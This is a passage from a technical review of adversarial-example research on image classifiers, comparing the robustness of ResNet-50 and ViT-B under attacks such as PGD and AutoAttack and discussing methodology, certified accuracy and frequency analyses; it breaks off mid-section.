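Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it remains correlated after an attacker changes the image within the budget. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model can rely on a faint texture that predicts "cat" as much as on visible ears that predict it equally well. An attacker can then alter the texture so that it indicates a different label, while leaving the ears intact.

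To test whether such fragile features exist, the team built a training set in which only they pointed to the right answer:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by taking the next class in the list.
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the ResNet-50 predict the target, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine larger ones.
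4. They labelled the altered image with the target class. A picture of a cat might now have the label "deer", although it still looked like a cat.
5. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
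| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a network that had learned from the visible content would have classified every cat as a deer. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class of ordinary photographs.

A reverse experiment changed CIFAR-10 images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images reached 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 95.3% and 0% after the same training on the original images. The data therefore affects robustness even when the training method stays the same. However, adversarial training on the original images reached 70.9% robust accuracy, so changing the data gave only part of the benefit of adversarial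 training.

### What the critics answered

One objection was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets, so some of the 63.3% in the table probably comes from such traces. With the next class as target, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. Goh concluded that the second version gives stronger evidence.

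*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that adversarial examples need not contain useful features. Nakkiran attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while penalising any perturbation that also fooled ten other ResNet-18s. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images but transferred to a newly trained ResNet-18 on only 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment, a network trained on these images scored 2.5% on normal test images, while one trained on PGD images scored 23.7%.

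Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. It contained nearly black and nearly white images, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule resists changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but after it was trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 made it fail on almost all test images. This supports an earlier suggestion in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) that overfitting can tilt the class boundary until it lies close to the data.

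The original team accepted these results and explained in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, or to the dataset alone. Their narrower claim has held up well. Standard attacks exploit fragile features that help with ordinary classification, so removing overfitting would not by itself make a network robust.

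### Newer theory and tests

Recent proofs support the linear argument for random networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) showed that a single gradient step changes the decision of a random two-class convolutional network with probability at least 95%. For a typical image x with n colour values, the step's ℓ2 length is on the order of ‖x‖/√n, roughly the size of one colour value.

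A simplified version of the proof, which follows the gradient continuously, rests on three facts that hold with high probability. The network's output has size at most a, its gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Along that distance, the gradient's length therefore stays above 2C/3. Moving against the gradient lowers a positive output by at least

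(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is greater than *a*, so the output changes sign. The same reasoning applies to a nonlinear network if its gradient changes little over a short distance.

The proof requires smooth activation functions, a fixed number of layers, and channel counts that don't grow too much. An earlier proof, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), does not restrict width, but it needs larger perturbations and gives no method for finding them. Neither proof covers a trained ResNet-50 or ViT-B, but both show that a network can be vulnerable before it has learned any features from data. The account based on fragile features does not explain this.

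Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition causes this vulnerability. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. For ResNet-18, they report only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, so it is still unclear whether superposition makes real image classifiers vulnerable.

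Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much images can vary while a network still confidently assigns them to one class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 gave the class a probability of 80%. The resulting images varied in over 130,000 effective dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, where they used a threshold on the match between image and text instead of a probability, the figure was over 135,000. If a class fills so much of the space, almost any image lies close to it.

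Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions with fewer dimensions, but this correlation doesn't show which causes which. The search for samples starts from noise and stops once the network is confident enough, so a network that is easy to fool will produce samples that still resemble noise, which gives a high measured dimension. The team's simplified model also gives a distance of at least √((150,528 − 130,000)/6), or about 58, between a random image and a region of 130,000 dimensions, far more than a 4/255 budget allows. The measured dimension is a lower bound, so the true distance may be smaller, but the published figure doesn't explain failures at 4/255.

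### What each account predicts for the two networks

| Account | Why both networks should fail | What could make them differ |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear behaviour | small effects add up in both | how quickly the gradient changes around an image |
| Input dimension | both receive 150,528 values | image size, and gradient size after training |
| Fragile features | both learn from similar photographs | which features each architecture learns |
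| Overfitting | both can fit mistakes in the training data | training recipe and amount of data |
| Superposition | both may represent more features than they have dimensions | how much the features overlap |
| Oversized class regions | both confidently assign noise-like images to classes | the dimension of those regions |

After ordinary training, both models fall to 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. This result is consistent with every explanation in the table, so it can't distinguish between them. Smaller budgets and transfer attacks are more informative. If only input dimension mattered, ResNet-50 and ViT-B would be about equally vulnerable at the same image size, and ViT-B would be easier to fool at 384×384 unless training counteracted the effect.

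The account based on fragile features predicts more specifically that attacks transfer better between models that rely on the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images relabelled with the help of a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. ViT-B should therefore resist attacks computed on ResNet-50 to the extent that it relies on different features, such as different image frequencies. Engstrom and colleagues note that some fragile features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

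## Is an ordinarily trained ViT-B harder to fool than ResNet-50?

The tested ViT-B/16 checkpoints mostly resist white-box attacks better than ResNet-50 and its close relatives when the perturbation budget is well below one grey level (1/255). At one grey level, which network is more robust depends on the attack and the pre-training data. At 4/255, AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks of both families to 0%. Training matters at least as much as architecture. Two ViT-B/16 checkpoints can differ in robust accuracy by almost 40 percentage points.

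### The first comparison, at one grey level

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti et al., 2021) compared ViTs with BiT ResNets. The checkpoints came from the developers of ViT and BiT and differed in pre-training data. The team attacked 1,000 validation images with FGSM and eight-step PGD, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The table gives robust accuracy for ViT-B/16, which has 86 million parameters, and a 101-layer ResNet, which has 45 million.

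| Pre-training data | ViT-B/16, FGSM | ResNet-101, FGSM | ViT-B/16, PGD | ResNet-101, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k only | 30.6% | 14.7% | 14.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet-21k | 31.3% | 33.5% | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| JFT-300M | 22.9% | 30.6% | 5.4% | 8.1% |

When trained on ImageNet-1k alone, ViT-B/16 was clearly harder to fool than the ResNet. With ImageNet-21k, the two did equally well under PGD, and with JFT-300M the ResNet did slightly better. Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded from their full set of models that more pre-training data improves robustness to attack, but ViT-B/16's accuracy under PGD fell with each larger dataset.

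The ResNets held up better against FGSM than against PGD. The team thinks this is likely because the ViT's first layer is a single linear projection over a whole image patch, which gives FGSM's one gradient step a pattern coordinated over a larger area. PGD recomputes the gradient several times, so it gains less from this.

The PGD attack in this study was fairly weak. Each of its eight steps changed a colour value by an eighth of a grey level, so a value reached the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changed sign. A stronger attack would probably lower all the PGD figures in the table, possibly by different amounts.

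### A quarter of a grey level

Shao and colleagues started from a much smaller budget, 0.001, and ran both AutoAttack and 40-step PGD. Their ViT-B/16 was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The table compares it with a network they call "ResNet50-32x4d", which was trained only on ImageNet-1k.

| Network and attack | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
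| ViT-B/16, PGD | 75.7% | 48.9% | 14.6% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| ResNet50-32x4d, PGD | 77.6% | 28.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| ViT-B/16, AutoAttack | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d, AutoAttack | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under AutoAttack, ViT-B/16 leads by 26.6 points at a perturbation budget of 0.001, by 5.2 points at 0.003 and by almost nothing at 0.005, which is 1.3 grey levels. Almost all of the lead is therefore at budgets below one grey level, the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store.

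The other network in the table is almost certainly a ResNeXt, not a ResNet-50. The suffix "32x4d" is the usual notation for ResNeXt, a ResNet variant that splits the 3×3 convolution in each block into 32 groups of four channels. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) lists a network under the same name and identifies it as ResNeXt50. Papers that cite 13.2% as ResNet-50's robust accuracy are therefore citing the result for a related network.

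Shao and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50, ResNet50-swsl, which was pre-trained on 940 million images. Its accuracy was 24.7% under PGD and 8.1% under AutoAttack at 0.001, so comparing ViT-B/16 with this network instead of the ResNeXt would widen the gap. But its training differs from ViT-B/16's even more than the ResNeXt's does.

Aldahdooh and colleagues' own results are less favourable to ViT-B/16 than their summary, which calls ViTs more robust than convolutional networks. They attacked 1,000 images with a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k:

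- Under ℓ∞ PGD and FGSM, ResNet-50 was harder to fool.
- Under ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 2, ViT-B/16 was harder to fool.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label, did worse against ViT-B/16 in its ℓ∞ form and about equally well against both networks in its ℓ2 form.

Their main ℓ∞ PGD comparison used a budget of one grey level. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found no PGD advantage at that budget for ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, although they used a different ResNet. Shao and colleagues found their large gap at a quarter of that budget.

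### The dispute over fairness

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that the ViT-B in such comparisons has 86 million parameters, while the convolutional network has about 25 million. The networks also differed in training data, number of passes through the data and augmentation.

Bai and colleagues therefore trained a more closely matched pair, DeiT-S and ResNet-50, for 100 passes each through ImageNet-1k. DeiT-S, with about 22 million parameters, reached 76.8% clean accuracy, and ResNet-50, with about 25 million, reached 76.9%. They ran AutoAttack on both models using the ImageNet validation set.

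| Network | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.001 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 17.8% | 0.0% |

The transformer still leads at the small budget, but by 4.3 points instead of 26.6. Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers are no more robust to attack than CNNs, but they base this mainly on adversarially trained networks. With ordinary training, DeiT-S was slightly more robust in their tests.

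Even these two models were trained differently. DeiT-S was trained with the AdamW optimiser and three strong kinds of augmentation (random distortions, blends of two images, and CutMix). ResNet-50 was trained with plain gradient descent with momentum, without these augmentations. The comparison is much better than the earlier ones because it controls for size, data, training length and clean accuracy, but the remaining 4.3 points could still come from the optimiser or the augmentation.

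The part of the objection about size has less support than the other part. In Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack results at 0.001, the Small version of each transformer did better than the Base version. ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy and ViT-B/16 kept 39.8%, while DeiT-S kept 30.2% and DeiT-B kept 20.4%. ViT-L/16 kept 46.6%, more than ViT-B/16 but less than ViT-S/16, so robustness did not rise steadily with size. ViT-B's lead therefore probably did not come from its extra parameters.

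The evidence about training is much stronger. Shao and colleagues' DeiT-S, a public checkpoint, kept 30.2% accuracy, while Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S kept 22.1% under the same attack and budget. The two teams tested different numbers of images, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain an eight-point difference. This difference between two models with the same architecture is larger than the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 in the matched comparison.

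Shao and colleagues replied that a shared training recipe can also be unfair, because it may suit some networks better than others. They preferred checkpoints that each network's developers had tuned separately. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) agreed in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, a study of natural changes to images. They pointed out that Bai and colleagues had cut DeiT's training from 300 passes to 100 and removed some of its regularisation, which lowered its accuracy.

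Pinto and colleagues also questioned whether parameter count is a good way to match networks for comparison. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have almost the same number of parameters, about 307 and 305 million, but ViT-L/16 needs four times as much computation.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is which of two downloadable networks is harder to fool, which calls for comparing them as published. The other is whether self-attention itself makes a network harder to fool. Answering that requires training both networks the same way, but no training recipe suits both equally well.

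### What happens under one shared recipe

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) matched training conditions more closely than Bai and colleagues did. They trained 49 architectures for 100 passes through the training data with the same basic augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). Only the optimiser differed, because transformers train badly with the one that suits most convolutional networks.

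Under AutoAttack, ViT-B/32 ranked second among the 49 models and ViT-B/16 fourth, with no convolutional network in the top five. This is the best evidence that some of the transformer's advantage at small budgets comes from the architecture. But the advantage depends on the attack. ResNets were more robust than ViTs under FGSM, as they were in some of Bhojanapalli and colleagues' tests. Under ℓ∞ PGD, DeiTs were more robust than ResNeXts at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

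The study also confirms Shao and colleagues' worry about shared training recipes. With the shared recipe, ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% clean accuracy, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. When Tang and colleagues switched ViT-B/16 to a recipe designed for vision transformers, its clean accuracy rose to 75.1%, but its robustness to the worst of several attacks at their smallest budgets fell from 22.3% to 18.7%.

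That fall is partly a matter of counting. The robustness rate appears to cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, since one network in the study has a higher rate than its clean accuracy. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that survived:

basic recipe: 0.223 × 66.7% = 14.8%

ViT recipe: 0.187 × 75.1% = 14.0%

By this measure, the better recipe hardly changed ViT-B/16's robustness. For most of the additional images that the model classified correctly, an attack could easily change its prediction.

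### When PGD makes a network look robust

Gradient masking occurs when misleading gradients make PGD fail, as in Croce and Hein's tests. It can arise by accident in ordinary training. Shao and colleagues' results at 0.001 show how much it could distort a ranking.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% | 9.1 |
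| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 76.7% | 63.4% | 59.8% | 3.6 |
| DeiT-B | 81.3% | 46.6% | 20.4% | 26.2 |
| DeiT-B, distilled | 81.8% | 55.6% | 42.7% | 12.9 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-S (convolutional) | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% | 26.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% | 15.0 |

Swin-S appears 12 points more robust than ResNeXt-50 under PGD but is five points less robust under AutoAttack. DeiT-B's lead over ResNeXt-50 shrinks from 18 points under PGD to seven under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD against every network here, so a drop alone does not prove masking. But the drops range from 4 to 32 points, so a ranking based on PGD is not reliable.

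A reader can look for a few warning signs in a robustness result. FGSM should not beat PGD at the same budget, because PGD can search the same region more thoroughly. An attack without gradients should not beat one that uses them. Accuracy should approach zero as the budget grows, because a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the whole picture.

Shao and colleagues tested whether PGD was optimising poorly by running it for more steps against ViT-S/16 and ResNet-18. The loss levelled off at a much lower value on ViT-S/16 than on ResNet-18, which suggests that PGD had not simply stopped too early. More steps can't correct a badly chosen loss, though, so AutoAttack is the better check. ViT-B/16's lead over ResNeXt-50 grew from 20.7 points under PGD to 26.6 under AutoAttack, so gradient masking probably does not explain the lead.

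### Sampling error and unequal starting points

For two networks with robust accuracies p₁ and p₂, each measured on n images, the 95% margin of error on the gap is approximately

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The AutoAttack results for ViT-B/16 and ResNeXt-50 on 1,000 images (39.8% and 13.2%) differ by 26.6 points. The margin of error for that gap is 3.7 points, so sampling error can't explain it. Bai and colleagues found a gap of 4.3 points on 50,000 images, with a margin of about 0.5. On 1,000 images, the margin would have been 3.5 points, and the gap would have been barely distinguishable from chance.

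The formula treats the two sets of images as independent, but most studies attack both networks on the same images. Then the gap depends only on the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, under attack, only the first network is right on 110 of 1,000 images and only the second is right on 90. The gap is two points, with a margin of about 2.8 points, regardless of how many of the other 800 images both networks get right. Few papers report these counts, although they would be easy to publish.

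Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs. Bai and colleagues measured the gap precisely, but only for two particular sets of weights. If they had trained each network five times from different random starts, the average gap might have been, say, two points or six.

Unequal clean accuracy also complicates comparisons. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly estimates the share of correct predictions that stay correct under attack. For the two models Shao and colleagues compared, this share is 53% for ViT-B/16 and 17% for ResNeXt-50. ViT-B/16 had the lower clean accuracy, so its lead under attack did not come from better accuracy on unaltered images.

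Aldahdooh and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking only images that all their networks classified correctly, so every network started at 100% accuracy. But this selects easy images, because even VGG16, the weakest network with an overall accuracy of 71.6%, had to classify each one correctly. The comparison therefore misses any advantage a network has on difficult images.

### One architecture, several checkpoints

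The first four rows of the gradient-masking table describe ViT-B/16 models, though the distilled DeiT-B has one extra token. Their robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 20.4% to 59.8%, a spread of 39.4 points. The gap between Shao and colleagues' ViT-B/16 and ResNeXt-50 is smaller, at 26.6 points.

The most robust of the four was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly. Shao and colleagues compare it to adversarial training, but with the perturbation applied to the weights instead of the image. None of the ResNets in their tables were trained this way, so the 59.8% is not evidence that transformers are harder to fool.

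Large-scale pre-training doesn't explain ViT-B/16's advantage either, at least in this study. The convolutional networks pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million images did no better than those without pre-training. Tang and colleagues found that ImageNet-21k pre-training made both ViTs and convolutional networks less robust to the worst of several attacks.

Preprocessing can change a result without anyone noticing. Shao and colleagues report 75.7% clean accuracy for ViT-B/16, while Aldahdooh and colleagues report 81.8% for a model with the same name and pre-training. The two papers' figures for ViT-S/16 are almost identical (77.6% and 77.9%), which suggests a cause that affects only some checkpoints.

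Pixel scaling may explain the discrepancy. Some ViT checkpoints need pixel values divided by 0.5, whereas the usual ImageNet setting divides red values by 0.229. With the ImageNet setting, such a ViT still classifies most images correctly, but every perturbation in the red channel is 2.2 times as large as it should be when it reaches the first layer. If this happened, the 39.8% figure may understate ViT-B/16's robustness. A different set of weights would also explain the discrepancy.

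Image size also affects the comparison. Bhojanapalli and colleagues resized pictures to 384 by 384 pixels for most of their models, instead of the usual 224 by 224. Tang and colleagues varied the input size within families of related convolutional networks and found that larger inputs made the networks easier to attack. Robust accuracies measured at the two sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

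### Certified accuracy

An attack can only show that a network fails. To get a guarantee, Shao and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which turns a classifier f into a new classifier g that votes over noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the most probable class of f(D(x + δ)), where δ is random noise with standard deviation σ

D is a denoiser, a separate network that removes most of the noise before f sees the image. Suppose that the leading class has probability p_A over the noisy copies and the runner-up has p_B. If an attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance r, the noisy copies of the old and new images still largely overlap, so these probabilities can't change much. In the worst case they become

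p_A → Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )

p_B → Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The leader stays ahead until the two are equal, which gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.32 can change g's answer. In practice, the software estimates the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

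Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that g classifies correctly with at least that radius. Shao and colleagues measured it with σ = 0.25.

| Network inside the smoothed classifier | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.4 | Radius 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 59.4% | 44.2% | 20.4% |
| DeiT-S | 63.5% | 49.5% | 26.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 51.6% | 39.2% | 18.8% |
| ResNet50 | 45.8% | 31.4% | 12.7% |

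Changing all 150,528 colour values by 0.001 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.388, so the middle column's radius of 0.4 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.001. The smoothed ViT-S/16 is therefore guaranteed at least 44.2% accuracy at that budget. A perturbation within a budget of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 size of up to 6.09, far larger than any radius in the table.

These guarantees apply to the smoothed classifiers, not to the plain networks, and the denoiser accounts for much of the difference. Shao and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each network and found this harder for ResNets. On noisy images after denoising, they report 64.8% accuracy for ViT-S/16 and 47.8% for their ResNets. Dividing the certified accuracy at radius 0.4 by these figures gives 68% for ViT-S/16 and 66% for ResNet50. The transformer's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from better accuracy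 on denoised images, with little sign that its correct answers are more stable.

### Newer measurements

Recent papers support Bai and colleagues more than they support the first claims. *In Transformer We Trust?*, a 2026 review of transformer failures, notes that early studies often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites 2022 work in which ordinarily trained transformers did not necessarily do better under attack.

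The most recent direct comparison of the two standard models is Shirian and colleagues' 2026 study of ℓ1 attacks, which fooled PyTorch's ResNet-50 more often than its ViT-B/16. The study avoids two of the problems above by using 1,000 images balanced across the classes and the preprocessing that matches each set of weights. However, the training recipes still differ, and the result may not hold for ℓ∞ attacks.

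A more useful test would run AutoAttack on both of PyTorch's ResNet-50 checkpoints and its ViT-B/16, at several ℓ∞ budgets up to 1/255. Comparing the two ResNet-50 checkpoints would show how much of the gap a newer training recipe can close.

### Natural corruption is a different test

Claims that ViTs are "more robust" often refer to their performance on images that nobody has attacked. ImageNet-C, the most common test of this kind, applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. The corruptions don't depend on the network, so the test measures how well it copes with typical damage, while an adversarial attack searches for the most harmful change it can find.

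Bai and colleagues found a much clearer transformer advantage on corrupted images than under attack, while Tang and colleagues found the opposite. Both used mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each type of corruption by that of an older network, AlexNet, and averages the results. The table gives 100 minus this error, so higher is better.

| Study and training | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
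|---|---|---|
| Tang, shared basic recipe | 41.4 | 30.0 (ViT-B/16) |
| Tang, ViT recipe for the transformer only | 41.4 | 41.5 (ViT-B/16) |
| Tang, ImageNet-21k pre-training | 42.7 | 50.2 (ViT-B/16) |
| Bai, a standard recipe for each | 42.1 | 52.0 (DeiT-S) |
| Bai, best recipe found for ResNet-50 | 47.7 | 52.0 (DeiT-S) |

ResNet-50 scores about the same in both studies under a basic training recipe. The studies disagree because the transformers' scores range from 30.0 to 52.0, depending mainly on augmentation and pre-training. When trained with little augmentation, ViT-B/16 classifies even clean images poorly, and it does worse on corrupted ones.

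Bai and colleagues make a stronger case that architecture matters for this test than for attacks. They varied ResNet-50's optimiser, learning-rate schedule and augmentation, but none of these changes closed the gap. They also trained a ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S, and it scored 45.8, well below the 52.0 of the DeiT-S it imitated. A DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 scored 50.7, more than six points above that ResNet-50. Pinto and colleagues are more sceptical. They included newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt and found no clear winner across a range of natural changes.

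The same training change can make a network more robust to image corruptions but less robust to adversarial attacks. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet-C score by 20 points but made the model less robust to the worst of several attacks. Data augmentation usually had the same two effects. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore not evidence that a network is hard to attack.

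Even without an attacker, which model fails less often can depend on how the images are changed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives scores of 39.3 for ResNet-50 and 25.1 for ViT-B/16 on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, and 7.4 and 11.6 under random perturbations. These are evidently failure rates, since the largest models have the lowest scores, so ViT-B/16 did better than ResNet-50 on the corrupted images but worse under random perturbations.

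## Which design features shape each model's weaknesses?

Normalisation layers make an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 easier to fool, and downsampling without blurring makes it more sensitive to shifts. Researchers showed both effects by changing the feature, retraining the network and measuring the result. The evidence about ViT-B is weaker. Fine-grained perturbations harm it less than convolutional networks, but the main comparisons used checkpoints that differed in training as well as design. A well-known proof shows that self-attention can be arbitrarily sensitive to its input, but it requires input values to be unlimited, and pixel values are limited.

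### Coarse and fine perturbations

The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times it repeats across the image. A gradual change in brightness across the sky has a low frequency, while fur and gravel contain high frequencies. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites each 224×224 colour channel as a weighted sum of 50,176 wave patterns, from uniform brightness to a pattern that alternates with every pixel.

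Shao and colleagues used the DCT to find out which frequencies make a PGD attack work. They ran 40 steps of PGD, transformed the perturbation, set some of the weights to zero and added what remained to the original image:

x_filtered = x + IDCT( M ⊙ DCT(x_adv − x) )

IDCT is the inverse transform, and M is a grid of zeros and ones that selects which weights to keep. The low-frequency filter keeps a 32 by 32 block of weights (2% of the total), and the high-frequency filter keeps 192 by 192 (73%). The table gives robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about 2.5 grey levels. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into the same 16-pixel patches as ViT-B/16 but mixes them with fixed weights instead of attention.

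| Network | Clean accuracy | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8% | 60.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet stem | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |

Under high-frequency perturbations, ViT-B/16 was ten times as accurate as ResNeXt-50, while low-frequency perturbations harmed both networks about equally. The networks can be fairly compared under the same filter, but the two filters can't be fairly compared with each other because one keeps 36 times as many weights as the other.

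The team filtered each perturbation after PGD had finished, so PGD did not optimise it for high frequencies alone. An attack restricted to high frequencies from the start would probably push ViT-B/16 below 33.4%.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that ViTs learn fewer fine features, such as edges and lines, that predict the class but are easy to alter. As evidence, they show pictures of first-block features, where edges are obvious for the convolutional networks but hard to see for ViT-B/16. However, they enlarged the ViT's input to 1,792 pixels across to match the feature map sizes. Each patch then covered an eighth of its usual width in the scene, which may itself have made edges harder to see.

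The MLP-Mixer result suggests that cutting the image into patches is not enough to protect a network from high-frequency perturbations. The protection in this ViT-B/16 could come from attention, but it could also come from pre-training on ImageNet-21k, since MLP-Mixer was trained only on ImageNet-1k.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found a difference between the two families. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, they removed the high frequencies from entire attacked images, not just from the perturbations. When only the lowest frequencies remained, convolutional networks classified attacked and unattacked images about equally well. ViT-B/16 and two other transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images, so part of the attack on them was in the images' coarse structure.

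However, these tests used small images, for which "high frequency" means something different. A 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image can hold at most 16 cycles from edge to edge, almost exactly the range of Shao and colleagues' low-frequency filter. So Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results can't confirm what happens at the high frequencies of a full-size photograph.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) measured the frequencies of PGD perturbations with a budget of 4/255 on full-size ImageNet photographs. An ordinarily trained ViT-B/16 relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 or a classifier built on an image-generating model did. The comparison did not include a ResNet.

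Liang and Pun found a negative similarity between an image's fine detail and perturbations averaged over ten models, which means the part the attacks share tends to flatten existing detail.

### Replacing the stem

The last row of the table above is a hybrid that passes the image through ResNet layers and gives the resulting features to the transformer in place of raw image patches. It has higher clean accuracy than the plain ViT-B/16 (84.0% against 75.7%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001 (27.7% against 39.8%). The hybrid is also more vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations and less vulnerable to low-frequency ones. At a budget of 0.01, high-frequency perturbations lower its accuracy by 77 points, compared with 42 for the plain ViT-B/16, while low-frequency ones lower it by 5 points, compared with 20.

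Shao and colleagues conclude that convolutional layers help a ViT learn fine features at the expense of robustness. This is plausible, but the comparison shows only a correlation, for several reasons:

- Both networks are public checkpoints that their developers tuned separately. Training alone can change a ViT-B/16's accuracy under this attack by almost 40 points, more than three times the difference here.
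- If incorrect pixel scaling lowered the plain ViT-B/16's results, its 39.8% is too low and the real difference is larger.
- A ResNet stem adds convolutions, normalisation, strided downsampling and depth all at once, so even a perfectly controlled swap would not show which of them matters.

Shao and colleagues also compared two sizes of T2T-ViT, a transformer that merges neighbouring tokens in its first layers. The 14-layer model kept 12.9% accuracy under attack, and the 24-layer model kept 20.8%. They attribute the improvement to the larger share of transformer blocks, but the 24-layer model also has wider tokens and almost three times as many parameters, so any of these differences could explain it.

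In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) made the opposite swap with better controls. They gave convolutional networks a ViT-style patch stem, trained every model with the same 300-pass DeiT recipe, and added blocks to keep computation similar. The table shows one of their four ResNet variants, which uses depth-wise convolutions (each filter covers a single channel). The last column is the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

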